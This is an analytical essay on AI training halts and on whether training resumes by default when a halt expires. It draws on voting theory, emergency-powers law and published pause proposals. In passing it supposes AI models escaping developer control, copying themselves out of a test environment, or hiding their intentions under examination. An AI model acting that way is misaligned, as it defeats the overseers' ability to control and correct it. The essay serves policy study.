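# Which default should apply when a temporary AI training halt expires

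## What a training halt is and what can follow its expiry

A training halt is a binding or voluntary stop to AI training above some threshold. In training, developers build a model's abilities by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, so a halt delays new, stronger models while people keep using existing ones. Governments or companies impose a halt because they suspect a danger, and they may give it an end date so that an emergency measure does not become permanent by default.

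Suppose that a council of governments hears that the next generation of AI models may be able to escape its developers' control, and halts all large training runs for 90 days. This length is realistic, since Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. By day 90, investigators have found mixed evidence. Some council members move to extend the halt and others move to end it, but neither motion gets enough votes, and the council adjourns. The default rule then determines whether a company may start a large training run on day 91.

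What happens after day 90 depends on what the council wrote, or forgot to write, three months earlier. Day 90 is the halt's expiry, the date on which it ends or must come up for decision again. The default is whatever applies after expiry if the council makes no decision. Under a permissive default, training may resume unless a renewal vote extends the halt. Under a restrictive default, the halt continues unless a lifting vote ends it. The usual legal form of a permissive default is a sunset clause, which ends a law or measure on a set date unless someone renews it.

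So the company may train on day 91 in one version of the story but not in the other, although the evidence and the members' opinions are the same in both. The versions differ in which side carries the burden of the vote, meaning the task of gathering enough votes to change the default outcome. The burden of proof, meaning the task of supplying the evidence needed for the decision, need not fall on the same side.

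### Length, silence and votes

People debating temporary halts tend to conflate three choices that a drafter can make separately: how long the halt lasts, what happens when it expires if no one acts, and how many votes it takes to change that default.

A 90-day halt and a ten-year halt can have the same default. Choosing the longer period postpones the problem of what happens after expiry but doesn't solve it. A short period also doesn't guarantee a short halt. Under a restrictive default, a 90-day halt could last for decades if its opponents never get the votes to end it. It could last as long under a permissive default if the council renewed it every 90 days.

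The number of votes needed to end or renew a halt matters as much as the default. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships for a minimum of around 14 years, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). After that, the limits continued by default, but any signatory could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, with no reason required. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty banning large training runs. Its limits also continue by default, but changing the treaty takes the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A halt that any one member can end, even if it continues by default, may well restrain less than one that expires by default but that a bare majority can keep renewing.

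A condition-based halt has no expiry date and ends when a stated test is met. This does little to avoid the question of a default, because somebody still has to decide whether the test is met. If that body cannot agree, the halt continues, so a condition-based halt works like a restrictive default unless its text provides otherwise.

### What "resume" can mean

If the halt was the only restriction in force, a company can resume training on day 91 without anyone's permission. But a government may already have licensing rules, or may have written some while the halt ran. In that case, expiry only restores the company's right to apply for a license. It might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the regulator might turn it down. Letting training resume is a much milder default when licensing rules apply than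 when no rules do, so anyone who attacks or defends it should specify which they mean.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes an example of the licensing version. Its halt would cover general models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10^25 operations of training computation, or are likely to exceed the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would have to approve new training runs above a lower threshold. The group suggests a billion parameters, a thousandth of the halt's limit. Developers would therefore always need permission to train large models, even after the halt ended.

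A halt can also end in steps. Finke assumes an agreement that caps the computing power used to train any one model, and distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Raising the cap gradually avoids one hazard of ending a long halt on a single day, which is that developers could immediately use all the better chips and methods that may have accumulated during it. This stock is known as an overhang. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes a calculation by the researcher Nora Belrose that if chip performance for the price keeps doubling every two and a half years, developers would have hardware 16 times better for the money after a ten-year halt. PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, but would also halt the relevant hardware improvements.

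### How published proposals handle the end

The best-known call for a halt set a minimum length but no end date. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

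The words "at least" make six months a minimum, and the letter contains no rule for month seven. It could be read as allowing training to resume then, since a company that promises six months has kept its promise when they are over. It could also be read as requiring a longer halt, because the signatories wrote elsewhere in the letter that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) conceded that the governance measures on the institute's list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute had not supplied a default for a halt that ended with that work unfinished.

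PauseAI rejects a fixed period in favor of a halt of "indeterminate length", which it distinguishes from the six months in the 2023 letter. Training above the threshold would stay off until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If the safety problem has no solution, the halt would never end. PauseAI states this restrictive default plainly, but its test for ending the halt is less clear. In one passage of its page on risks, PauseAI would resume training once there is a "good enough consensus" on how to develop AI that shares human aims, with systems in place to do so carefully and democratically. In another, it would resume when provably safe AI becomes possible. Experts might agree that a method works long before anyone could prove it, and they might never get a proof. A council applying both tests could therefore split evenly on whether to resume,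 and under PauseAI's rule the halt would then continue.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, so even if both were met, it would stay in force until someone lifted it. The statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how buy-in would be measured, and it does not provide for a vote. It would be unfair to expect that detail from a public petition, but a government that adopted the wording as law would have enacted a restrictive default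 without a procedure for lifting it.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants superintelligence postponed until it can be built safely, drafted a treaty. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22, which would take 16 of the H100 chips common in 2025 about a week. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years, starting three years in, but the conference only assesses how the agreement is working. If it ends without a conclusion, the agreement continues unchanged.

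A government also cannot return to large-scale training on its own by withdrawing from the agreement. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition familiar from arms control treaties. During those 12 months it must hand over or disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence, using force as a last resort.

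This is deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and that a pause of, say, five years might not be enough. They want an agreement that can hold for a long time even if leaders later think a shorter halt is acceptable. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI systems to their intended goals. But these appear in the discussion that accompanies the draft, as things the conditions "may include", and not in the article on duration.

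The same draft also contains a small permissive default. Article III lets the head of the agreement's technical body change the computation thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. If the head lowered the ceiling from 10^24 operations to 10^23 and the two governments could not agree, the ceiling would return to 10^24 on day 31. "Resume" here means returning to the older, looser limit, above which training would still be permanently prohibited. But Article IV also lets the technical body pause a particular training run, or a class of runs, until it judges them safe to proceed. That order has no end date, though a Council member could veto it. One treaty can evidently use both defaults, depending on what is being halted and who orders the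 halt.

Finke is one of the few writers to focus on how a halt agreement ends, and notes that the mechanism for weakening or closing such an agreement "has received little attention". Older treaties are of limited help because none of the arms-control and environmental agreements Finke compared, from the Washington treaty to the Paris Agreement, specifies criteria for voiding the treaty entirely. Their drafters worried mainly about states leaving early.

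Finke's own recommendation is an agreement that should end after five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may agree to extend for two more years or to terminate. Any party could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. The wording "should end after 5 years" suggests a permissive default. But Finke does not spell out what happens if the parties agree neither on the conditions nor on whether to extend or terminate, which is a real possibility after five years of disagreement.

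| Proposal | Length | If nobody decides | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | At least six months | Not stated | Not stated |
| PauseAI | Until training is safe and under democratic control | Halt continues | An agency approves individual runs |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | At least until two conditions hold | Prohibition continues | Not stated |
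| Scher and colleagues, main limits | Unlimited | Limits continue | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency changes | 30 days | Change lapses | Executive Council, each member holding a veto |
| Finke | Five years, perhaps two more | Agreement appears to end | The parties, by agreement |

### Who could order a halt today

The council in the opening example does not exist. As of early December 2026, no international body has a mandate to order a worldwide halt on AI training. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that their job is to assess evidence and build agreement among countries. A former UN diplomat who helped create the panel told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review the two bodies, and perhaps give them "more teeth",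 comes in 2027 or 2028.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Barbados by urging member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if states meet that deadline, the framework might not include the power to stop a training run. The UN Security Council can already impose binding measures when it finds a threat to international peace, and it might in principle extend that power to AI. But the United States and China could each veto such a measure, which would mainly restrain their own companies.

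For now, the power to slow or stop AI development belongs to "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them", as Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker. The United States, the most important of those governments, has so far preferred light regulation. The agreement that President Trump and leading technology executives reached in September 2026 dealt mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A halt in the near future would most likely be a national order or a company's own promise. If it is a company's promise, there may be no vote on day 90, and the default is whatever the company announced at the start, if it announced anything.

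## How the default settles the result when neither side has enough votes

When a council does vote on day 90, the default matters only if neither side can win. Suppose the council from the opening example has 15 members and needs 10 votes for any decision, whether to renew the halt or to lift it. If 10 or more members want the halt, it continues under either default, because they can pass a renewal vote and block a lifting vote. If 5 or fewer want it, at least 10 want to lift it, so it ends under either default. If 6 to 9 want it, neither side has 10 votes, so the default determines the result.

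| Members who want the halt | Under a permissive default | Under a restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | Continues, by renewal vote | Continues |
| 8 or 9 | Ends, against the majority | Continues |
| 6 or 7 | Ends | Continues, against the majority |
| 0 to 5 | Ends | Ends, by lifting vote |

Nine of 15 members are too few to extend a halt under a permissive default or to end one under a restrictive default, so the other six can block them. Whether a minority should have that power is a moral question that depends largely on whether it would be worse to end a halt wrongly or to continue one wrongly.

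The size of this middle range depends on the threshold. If a council has n members and needs q votes, where q is more than half of n, the default decides at 2q − n − 1 possible vote counts. On a council of 15, a threshold of ten gives four such counts and a threshold of twelve gives eight. If decisions must be unanimous, there are 14, so the default decides unless all members agree. With a simple majority of eight there are none, and the default makes no difference as long as everyone votes. A drafter could also raise the threshold with each renewal, so that a halt needs broader support the longer it runs.

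Even when renewal needs only a simple majority, the default can settle the result if a second body must also agree. If one chamber of a national legislature votes to renew a halt and the other refuses, the default applies, however large the majority in each chamber.

### Absence, abstention and delay

The council needs ten votes out of all 15 members, however many attend, so anyone who doesn't vote helps the side the default favors. Suppose 11 members want to keep the halt, but two of them miss the meeting. Under a permissive default, the renewal motion gets nine votes and the halt ends, although only four members wanted that. Under a restrictive default, the halt continues whether or not those two attend.

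Counting only the votes cast would help here, since nine out of 13 is more than two thirds. But a quorum rule can bring the problem back. If the council needs 12 members to meet, the four opponents can stay away, leaving only 11, and the halt lapses without a vote.

When a decision requires a fixed number of votes, abstaining has the same effect as being absent, and it is easier to defend in public. A government that wants to offend neither its AI companies nor its voters can abstain, and the outcome it did not want to vote for will then take effect by default.

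The default determines which side benefits from delay. Under a permissive default, opponents of the halt need only delay the renewal vote until day 90, perhaps by asking for one more round of tests. The council can still pass a new halt on day 95, but by then companies may have started training. A restrictive default has no such deadline, so supporters of the halt can ask for another round of tests every month, and the halt stays in force while they do.

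### Bargaining over the terms of a renewal

So far the members have had only two choices, to keep the halt or to end it. In practice, someone writes a motion with specific terms, such as how long a renewal lasts, and the default affects which terms the others will accept.

The standard account of how a default affects the result of a vote comes from local referendums on public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law sets in advance, such as no spending or last year's budget. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. The official wants to spend as much as possible, and so proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters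 prefer to the fallback.

The official therefore gains from a bad fallback. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it can only raise the budget that voters approve. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one voters will accept. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. If a new bridge is worth building, a cost-benefit analysis would set its size without regard to the condition of the old one.

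The same thing can happen on day 90. A renewal needs ten votes, so if the 15 members are ranked from most to least cautious, the tenth decides whether it passes. Suppose this member wants 60 more days of halt and dislikes a renewal that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount. The chair wants the longest halt possible and controls which motions reach the floor. If the fallback is no halt, the tenth member will accept anything up to 120 days, so the chair proposes 120. If the fallback were an automatic 30-day extension, the tenth member would accept at most 90 days, so the abrupt ending leads to a longer renewal.

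Romer and Rosenthal made this point about sunset laws themselves. The US Congress was then considering a bill that would have required it to reauthorise federal programs at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programs. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agencies that wrote the proposals when a majority would not let their programs end. A fallback above zero would control spending better.

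Under a restrictive default, the advantage can go to a chair who wants training to resume. A vote to lift the halt also needs ten votes, but these now come from the least cautious members first, so the sixth most cautious member decides. Suppose she wants 90 more days of halt but expects a failed motion to mean at least another year. She will vote to lift the halt today, with no further conditions, if that is the only motion on offer. A default meant to protect the halt can therefore lead the council to end it sooner than she wanted.

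This all depends on the chair controlling the agenda. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote in which everyone takes part, an official who knows what every voter wants, and no rival proposals or vote trading. Their later paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), considers uncertain turnout and repeated elections. On most councils, a member who wanted 60 days could propose it. The model fits best in the last hours before expiry, when there is no time for a second motion. It also applies only if the deciding member fears the fallback. If the tenth member is happy for training to resume, no renewal passes and the halt expires, as the drafters of the sunset clause intended.

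### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's fallback

Under a restrictive default, a halt continues until the council lifts it, and then stays off until the council adopts another. Each decision therefore becomes the fallback for the next, which economists call an endogenous status quo. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the theory. Under a permissive default with short renewals, the fallback at every expiry is no halt.

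The difference matters because members who expect to meet again will vote with the next meeting in mind. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models two players who choose between two policies in each of infinitely many periods. The policy from the previous period stays in place unless both players agree to change it. Events shift both players' preferences from one period to the next, but one player always leans further toward one of the policies than the other player does.

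The two policies could be a halt and no halt, and the players a cautious government and a bolder one. Say that a government gains θ in the current period from a halt and −θ from no halt, so that θ is positive when the evidence makes it want one. It votes for the halt if θ is greater than a cutoff c, where

c = (δ/2) × [V(no halt) − V(halt)].

Here δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, and V is the value of entering the next period with that policy as the fallback. If the fallback were the same whatever the governments did, c would be zero and each would vote on the current evidence alone. When the fallback depends on what they do, the cautious government has a negative cutoff. It votes to keep the halt even when the evidence mildly favors lifting it, because it may not be able to get the halt back. The bolder government has a positive cutoff and, for fear of being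 unable to end a halt later, refuses one that it would mildly prefer today.

This distortion reinforces itself because the fallback only matters when the players disagree. If each expects more disagreement, each has more reason to defend its preferred fallback, which produces more disagreement. In one calculation by Dziuda and Loeper, both players favor the same policy on average, though one only barely. Their preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote against each other in 77%. If the players are far enough apart and care enough about the future, they almost always vote against each other, and the policy stops responding to events. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that this gridlock can occur even between players with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

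The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues resembles this set-up, since the United States and China would both have to agree to any change in its main limits. If the model is right, each government would sometimes vote against a change it thought sensible at the time.

A larger council that needs a supermajority behaves much like two players. Dziuda and Loeper prove that the result depends on two members, one whose vote is decisive for imposing a halt and one whose vote is decisive for lifting it. On the 15-member council, these are the tenth most cautious member, whose support any new halt needs, and the sixth most cautious, whose support any vote to lift a halt needs. A higher threshold moves the two further apart in that ranking and makes each of them vote more defensively. With a simple majority, the eighth member decides both questions, and she has no reason to vote against her current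 view because she can reverse any decision later. In a later article, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), Dziuda and Loeper find that the distortion also grows when conditions are more volatile and when voters expect their successors to be more polarised. A council on AI would probably have a high threshold, and the evidence before it could change within months.

On this basis, Dziuda and Loeper argue for automatic sunset clauses, which apply to every measure without a separate vote. They argue that an automatic clause keeps today's decision from setting tomorrow's default, so members can agree to a measure without worrying about how to undo it. The more usual argument for such clauses is that they force a review. Dziuda and Loeper cite 24 US states where laws automatically end certain public agencies, boards or commissions, and the British income tax, which falls to zero if Parliament fails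 to renew it each year. The tax also shows that a permissive default may do little to restrain a measure that nearly everyone wants.

Three things limit how far this supports a permissive default for AI. First, the argument supports a fixed fallback but not any particular one. The two decisions would be just as separate if permission to train lapsed every 90 days and the halt returned unless the council renewed the permission. Second, a fixed fallback is not always best. If conditions alternate between long phases, a moving fallback can do slightly better, because the players will probably have agreed on a policy that suits the current phase. "No halt" would be a poor fallback throughout several dangerous years. Third, members who must negotiate over whether to include a sunset clause may divide over it in the same way that they divide over the measure. Dziuda and Loeper suspect this but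 leave the question open.

A fixed fallback also makes the outcome depend on who writes the next proposal. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) study two parties that must agree on public spending while their needs change and the power to propose passes between them at random. If spending lapses to zero each period, its new level depends on which party proposes. If it carries over, the parties either get stuck at the old level or the result again depends on the next proposer. They do better when they can combine temporary and permanent spending. Over more than two periods, they can use sunset clauses with different dates, but only if they can foresee how their needs will change.

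Nobody can predict in that way when a new AI model will become safe to train. For unpredictable changes, Bowen and colleagues recommend rules that tie spending to conditions, as in Canada, where people can claim unemployment benefits for longer if local unemployment is high. Such a rule needs a condition that the parties can write down and check. A council can look up an unemployment rate, but its members may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, for the same reasons they disagree about the halt.

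A measure that carries over can also be better for everyone. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) compare spending that continues until someone changes it with spending that expires each period. In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own side. Spending that continues produces more of the public good, and both parties can expect to be better off with it if they are patient, not very polarised, and likely to alternate in power. A safety inspectorate might be a public good of this kind, since it is hard to build one if its funding may disappear every 90 days.

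These models come from budgets and ordinary legislation. Dziuda and Loeper assume that today's policy changes the fallback but not what the players will want later. That assumption fits AI badly, because a training run that produced an uncontrollable system would change every later decision, and the overhang from a long halt might too. The models explain why members may vote against their own reading of the evidence, but they do not show how much harm either default would cause.

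### How the default affects the vote to start a halt

The members know the default when they first vote on the halt, so the default can affect whether the halt passes at all. Suppose seven of the 15 members want a halt on any terms, four would accept a 90-day halt but not one they might be unable to end, and four are opposed. The halt passes with 11 votes if the default is permissive, but if the default is restrictive, it gets only seven votes and fails, and companies continue training.

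The four members in the middle have good reason to worry about a restrictive default, because the halt needs votes from them to start but could continue without their support. If they are satisfied by day 90 that training is safe, they and the four opponents will have eight votes to lift the halt, two short of the ten they need. The seven supporters could then keep it in place for as long as they liked. Under a permissive default, those seven would need three of the four to renew it.

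Dziuda and Loeper give an example in which this effect is large enough to defeat the purpose of the rule. Three voters choose repeatedly between two policies, one of which can be treated as a halt. Dziuda and Loeper compare a simple majority for every decision with a rule under which two votes can impose a halt but all three voters must agree to lift it. With a simple majority, there is no halt in 69% of periods over the long run. The second rule would reduce that to 55% if everyone voted only on current conditions. But the voters look ahead, and under the second rule there is no halt in 99.96% of periods. The middle voter almost never agrees to a halt, because ending it would require the consent of the most cautious voter. The 99.96% figure depends on the preferences chosen for the three voters, but Dziuda and Loeper find more generally in their 2018 article that voters work against a bias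 built into the voting rule.

Legislators may respond to the same fear by choosing a worse measure. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) shows that they will sometimes reject an efficient policy and accept a wasteful one because it will be easier to repeal. The paper quotes the conservative commentator Jim Manzi, who called a carbon tax a "one-way door" in 2008, and suggests that some Republicans may have preferred clumsier rules on power plants for this reason. In the paper's model, this happens when conditions are volatile and the legislators' views are moderately far apart. If their views are very close, they expect to agree on repeal anyway, and if they are very far apart, even a wasteful policy is hard to repeal.

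The 15-member council could make the same trade. A ban on every large training run, including harmless ones, would annoy so many members that it would be easier to lift than a ban on only the riskiest runs. Members who feared a permanent halt might therefore vote for the broader ban. A sunset clause would give them the same reassurance without stopping harmless runs.

A permissive default can lose votes too. Some members may refuse a halt they think is too short to matter. Locating the chips and hiring inspectors might use up most of the 90 days, and the public might take the expiry as a sign that the danger had passed. If two of the seven firm supporters refuse for these reasons, the permissive version gets nine votes and fails by one. The restrictive version also fails, with seven, although 11 of the 15 members want a halt of some kind.

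The result depends on how many members hold each objection. If seven members would accept either version, one would accept only a temporary halt, and three would accept only a lasting one, then the restrictive version passes with ten votes and the permissive version fails with eight.

Refusing a short halt is harder to justify than refusing an open-ended one. In Austen-Smith and colleagues' model, the legislators who most want to intervene can gain from an easily repealed measure, because the others would have blocked a more durable one. A member who votes against a 90-day halt because it is too short is betting either that the council will later agree to a longer one or that a short halt is worse than none.

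## The argument for letting development resume

Under a permissive default, six members of the 15-member council can end a halt that the other nine want to keep. The liberal argument for accepting that result is that a government must justify its restrictions, while people don't have to justify being left alone. In an emergency, a government may restrict first and explain fully later, because it claims that a danger is present and there is no time to wait. That claim is about conditions at the time, which may change. So anyone who wants the restriction to continue must make the claim again, using current evidence, and win agreement to it.

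On this view, the warning that led the council to halt training justified stopping for 90 days. By day 91 that warning is three months old, and the members who still believe in the danger have to persuade ten of the council's 15 members that it remains.

### Why emergency powers should lapse

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) developed this argument for government responses to terrorism. He feared a cycle in which every attack produces repressive laws that remain after the panic ends. He thought refusing all emergency powers would not prevent this cycle, because no elected government can do nothing after an attack. He would instead allow harsh measures for a short time, including detention without the usual evidence, and make them steadily harder to continue.

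A president or prime minister could act alone for a week or two at most, while the legislature convened. The emergency would then expire unless a majority approved it for two or three months. Each later extension would last two months and need a larger majority than the one before, up to 80%. Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator", though he wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact numbers. On the council of 15, it would work as follows.

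| Period | Share needed | Votes needed | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Next two months | 60% | 9 | 7 |
| Next two months | 70% | 11 | 5 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 12 | 4 |

A halt with 11 firm supporters would pass the first three votes and fail the fourth, after six or seven months, unless new evidence won over a twelfth member.

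Ackerman favours repeated votes partly because each one forces a public debate about whether the emergency is still necessary, which makes people less likely to come to see it as normal. The rising threshold also gives a government reason to use its powers carefully, since it will soon need opposition votes. And it helps legislators who dislike the measures but dare not oppose them straight after an attack. They can vote yes twice and then say that the situation has stabilised. A council member who fears being blamed if a dangerous model gets loose could do the same.

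Ackerman's scheme is hard to apply to AI because he built it for threats that a state will survive. He says that terrorism does not endanger the existence of established Western democracies, and he accepts that a society fighting for its survival is in a different position. Many supporters of an AI halt believe they are in that position.

The other difficulty is that some claims of danger stay valid longer than others. After a terrorist attack, each week without another is some evidence that a second attack is not coming. But if the council imposed its halt because nobody knew how to control a certain kind of model, ninety days in which nobody trained such a model are no evidence that anyone now knows how. A halt based on one model's bad test result is more like the terrorism case, because the developer may have fixed the fault since. How long the justification lasts therefore depends on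 the reason the council gave when it imposed the halt.

### What a second vote can add

Gersen points out in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that the choice of default matters simply because getting anything through a legislature takes so much effort. An argument for expiry therefore need not rest on distrust of government.

American politicians were arguing in the 1780s about whether laws should expire unless renewed. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would oblige legislators to reconsider the army regularly, in a public vote. When the first Congress debated import duties, some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could then block the repeal. The side that wanted an end date won. Gerry's objection also applies to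 a default that keeps AI training restricted until lawmakers vote to lift the restriction.

Gersen argues that laws on newly recognised risks should normally be temporary, because legislators often get their first response wrong and will know at least as much a few years later. People also tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid and recent. A temporary law lets the government act while the public is frightened without making that response permanent. An AI halt imposed after an alarming report closely fits this argument.

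He warns that if the first decision was probably right, a second vote adds little knowledge and gives opponents a chance to end a good policy. He adds that legislators may scrutinise a law less because it is temporary, and that the public may have underestimated the risk before it became visible, in which case its alarm corrects an earlier mistake. Kysar (2011) goes further and argues that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She thinks lawmakers probably can't tell when a sunset is appropriate or how long it should run.

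A second vote also improves on the first only if the members learn something in between. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a halt would make safety research worse because researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. If Belrose is right, the council may know little more on day 90 than it did on day one. That is a reason to let training resume for anyone who thinks more training is the only way to learn more, but it also weakens Gersen's reason for an end date.

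### The fear of an indefinite pause

The best-known version of this argument about AI is Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which appeared in the months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. His estimate is a judgment with no calculation behind it, and the wide range shows how unsure he was.

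Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, or regulate so strictly that the effect was the same. Or they could impose a temporary halt and keep extending it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. He thought extension the natural outcome for AI, for three reasons:

- Many people want proof that a system is safe, and Barnett doubted that anyone could supply it within decades, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination.
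- The overhang grows as the halt goes on, so ending it looks more dangerous every year.
- People who want to protect jobs, or who simply dislike change, may join the original supporters and defend the halt for reasons of their own.

The last of these can entrench a restriction, so that it outlasts the reason for it. None of the three depends on a restrictive default, because members who insist on proof would also vote for every renewal.

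Barnett's other worry was enforcement. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although all of them lose revenue to havens, because each country gains by becoming one. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Training is also getting cheaper. Barnett cited an estimate that 10^24 operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level system, and put the price of that much computation at about $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and one study of computer vision found that better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every nine months. If an international ban on hardware made chips 11 times as expensive but both trends continued, they would cancel the increase in about two years.

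Barnett argued that to maintain a pause for decades, governments would have to monitor research and small computers everywhere, and would probably need a global police state to do it. He admitted that this conclusion was uncertain. Belrose similarly warned that the authority needed to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. Belrose also thought a global pause unlikely, and expected any actual pause to cover only some countries while others raced ahead.

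Both writers start from a presumption against restriction. Belrose puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments do not halt most new technologies, and Barnett calls his baseline a presumption in favor of innovation. This argument applies to the first vote, on whether to impose a halt. A council that imposed one with ten votes has already decided that its supporters met their burden, at least for 90 days. Anyone who argues that the burden returns at expiry must also show that the original evidence no longer suffices.

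Barnett's position is also more conditional than his title suggests. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more harm than good, and he was open to requiring licenses to deploy powerful systems. He agreed that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence fell well short of showing that it was, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and act on it. A council voting today would have to decide whether much stronger models make catastrophe clearly imminent, and Barnett's 2023 answer can't settle that.

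### Whether a pause can set its own end

Readers who replied beneath Barnett's essay disputed both the forecast and the definition. One thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because states would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept it. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. The reader's point is still a good argument against the forecast of a police state, but it is also a problem for supporters of a long halt, since it assumes that governments would abandon the halt once enforcement became too harsh.

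Another reader objected that a pause doesn't have to stop everything until some distant date. Research could continue, and regulators could allow particular kinds of system once experts concluded they were safe, so the halt would include conditions for ending it. Barnett replied that "moratorium" doesn't normally mean this, and that he would accept lasting rules against dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them.

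Stating conditions for ending a halt answers the complaint that it has no foreseeable end, but only if somebody can meet them. "Provably safe" has the defect that Barnett describes. A narrower condition might be that the developer has fixed the fault that let a model copy itself out of a test environment, and that outside testers can no longer reproduce the escape. A company could do that in weeks, but the condition covers only the danger the council already knew about.

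Even under a narrow condition, the halt continues if the council is split on the testers' report. Conditions therefore reduce the risk that the halt becomes entrenched but do not remove it, so a liberal would still want a date after which supporters must win a vote to keep the halt.

### What emergency laws show about end dates

All of this assumes that an end date restrains the people who hold emergency power. The longest record comes from the United States, where a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect. One dated from the banking crisis of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Ackerman notes that President Truman's Korean War emergency of 1950 later served as a basis for an unrelated embargo against Cuba.

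Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and made each new one lapse after a year unless the president renews it. This is formally a permissive default, but the president can renew an emergency just by publishing a notice and informing Congress, without a vote.

The Act originally let majorities in both chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

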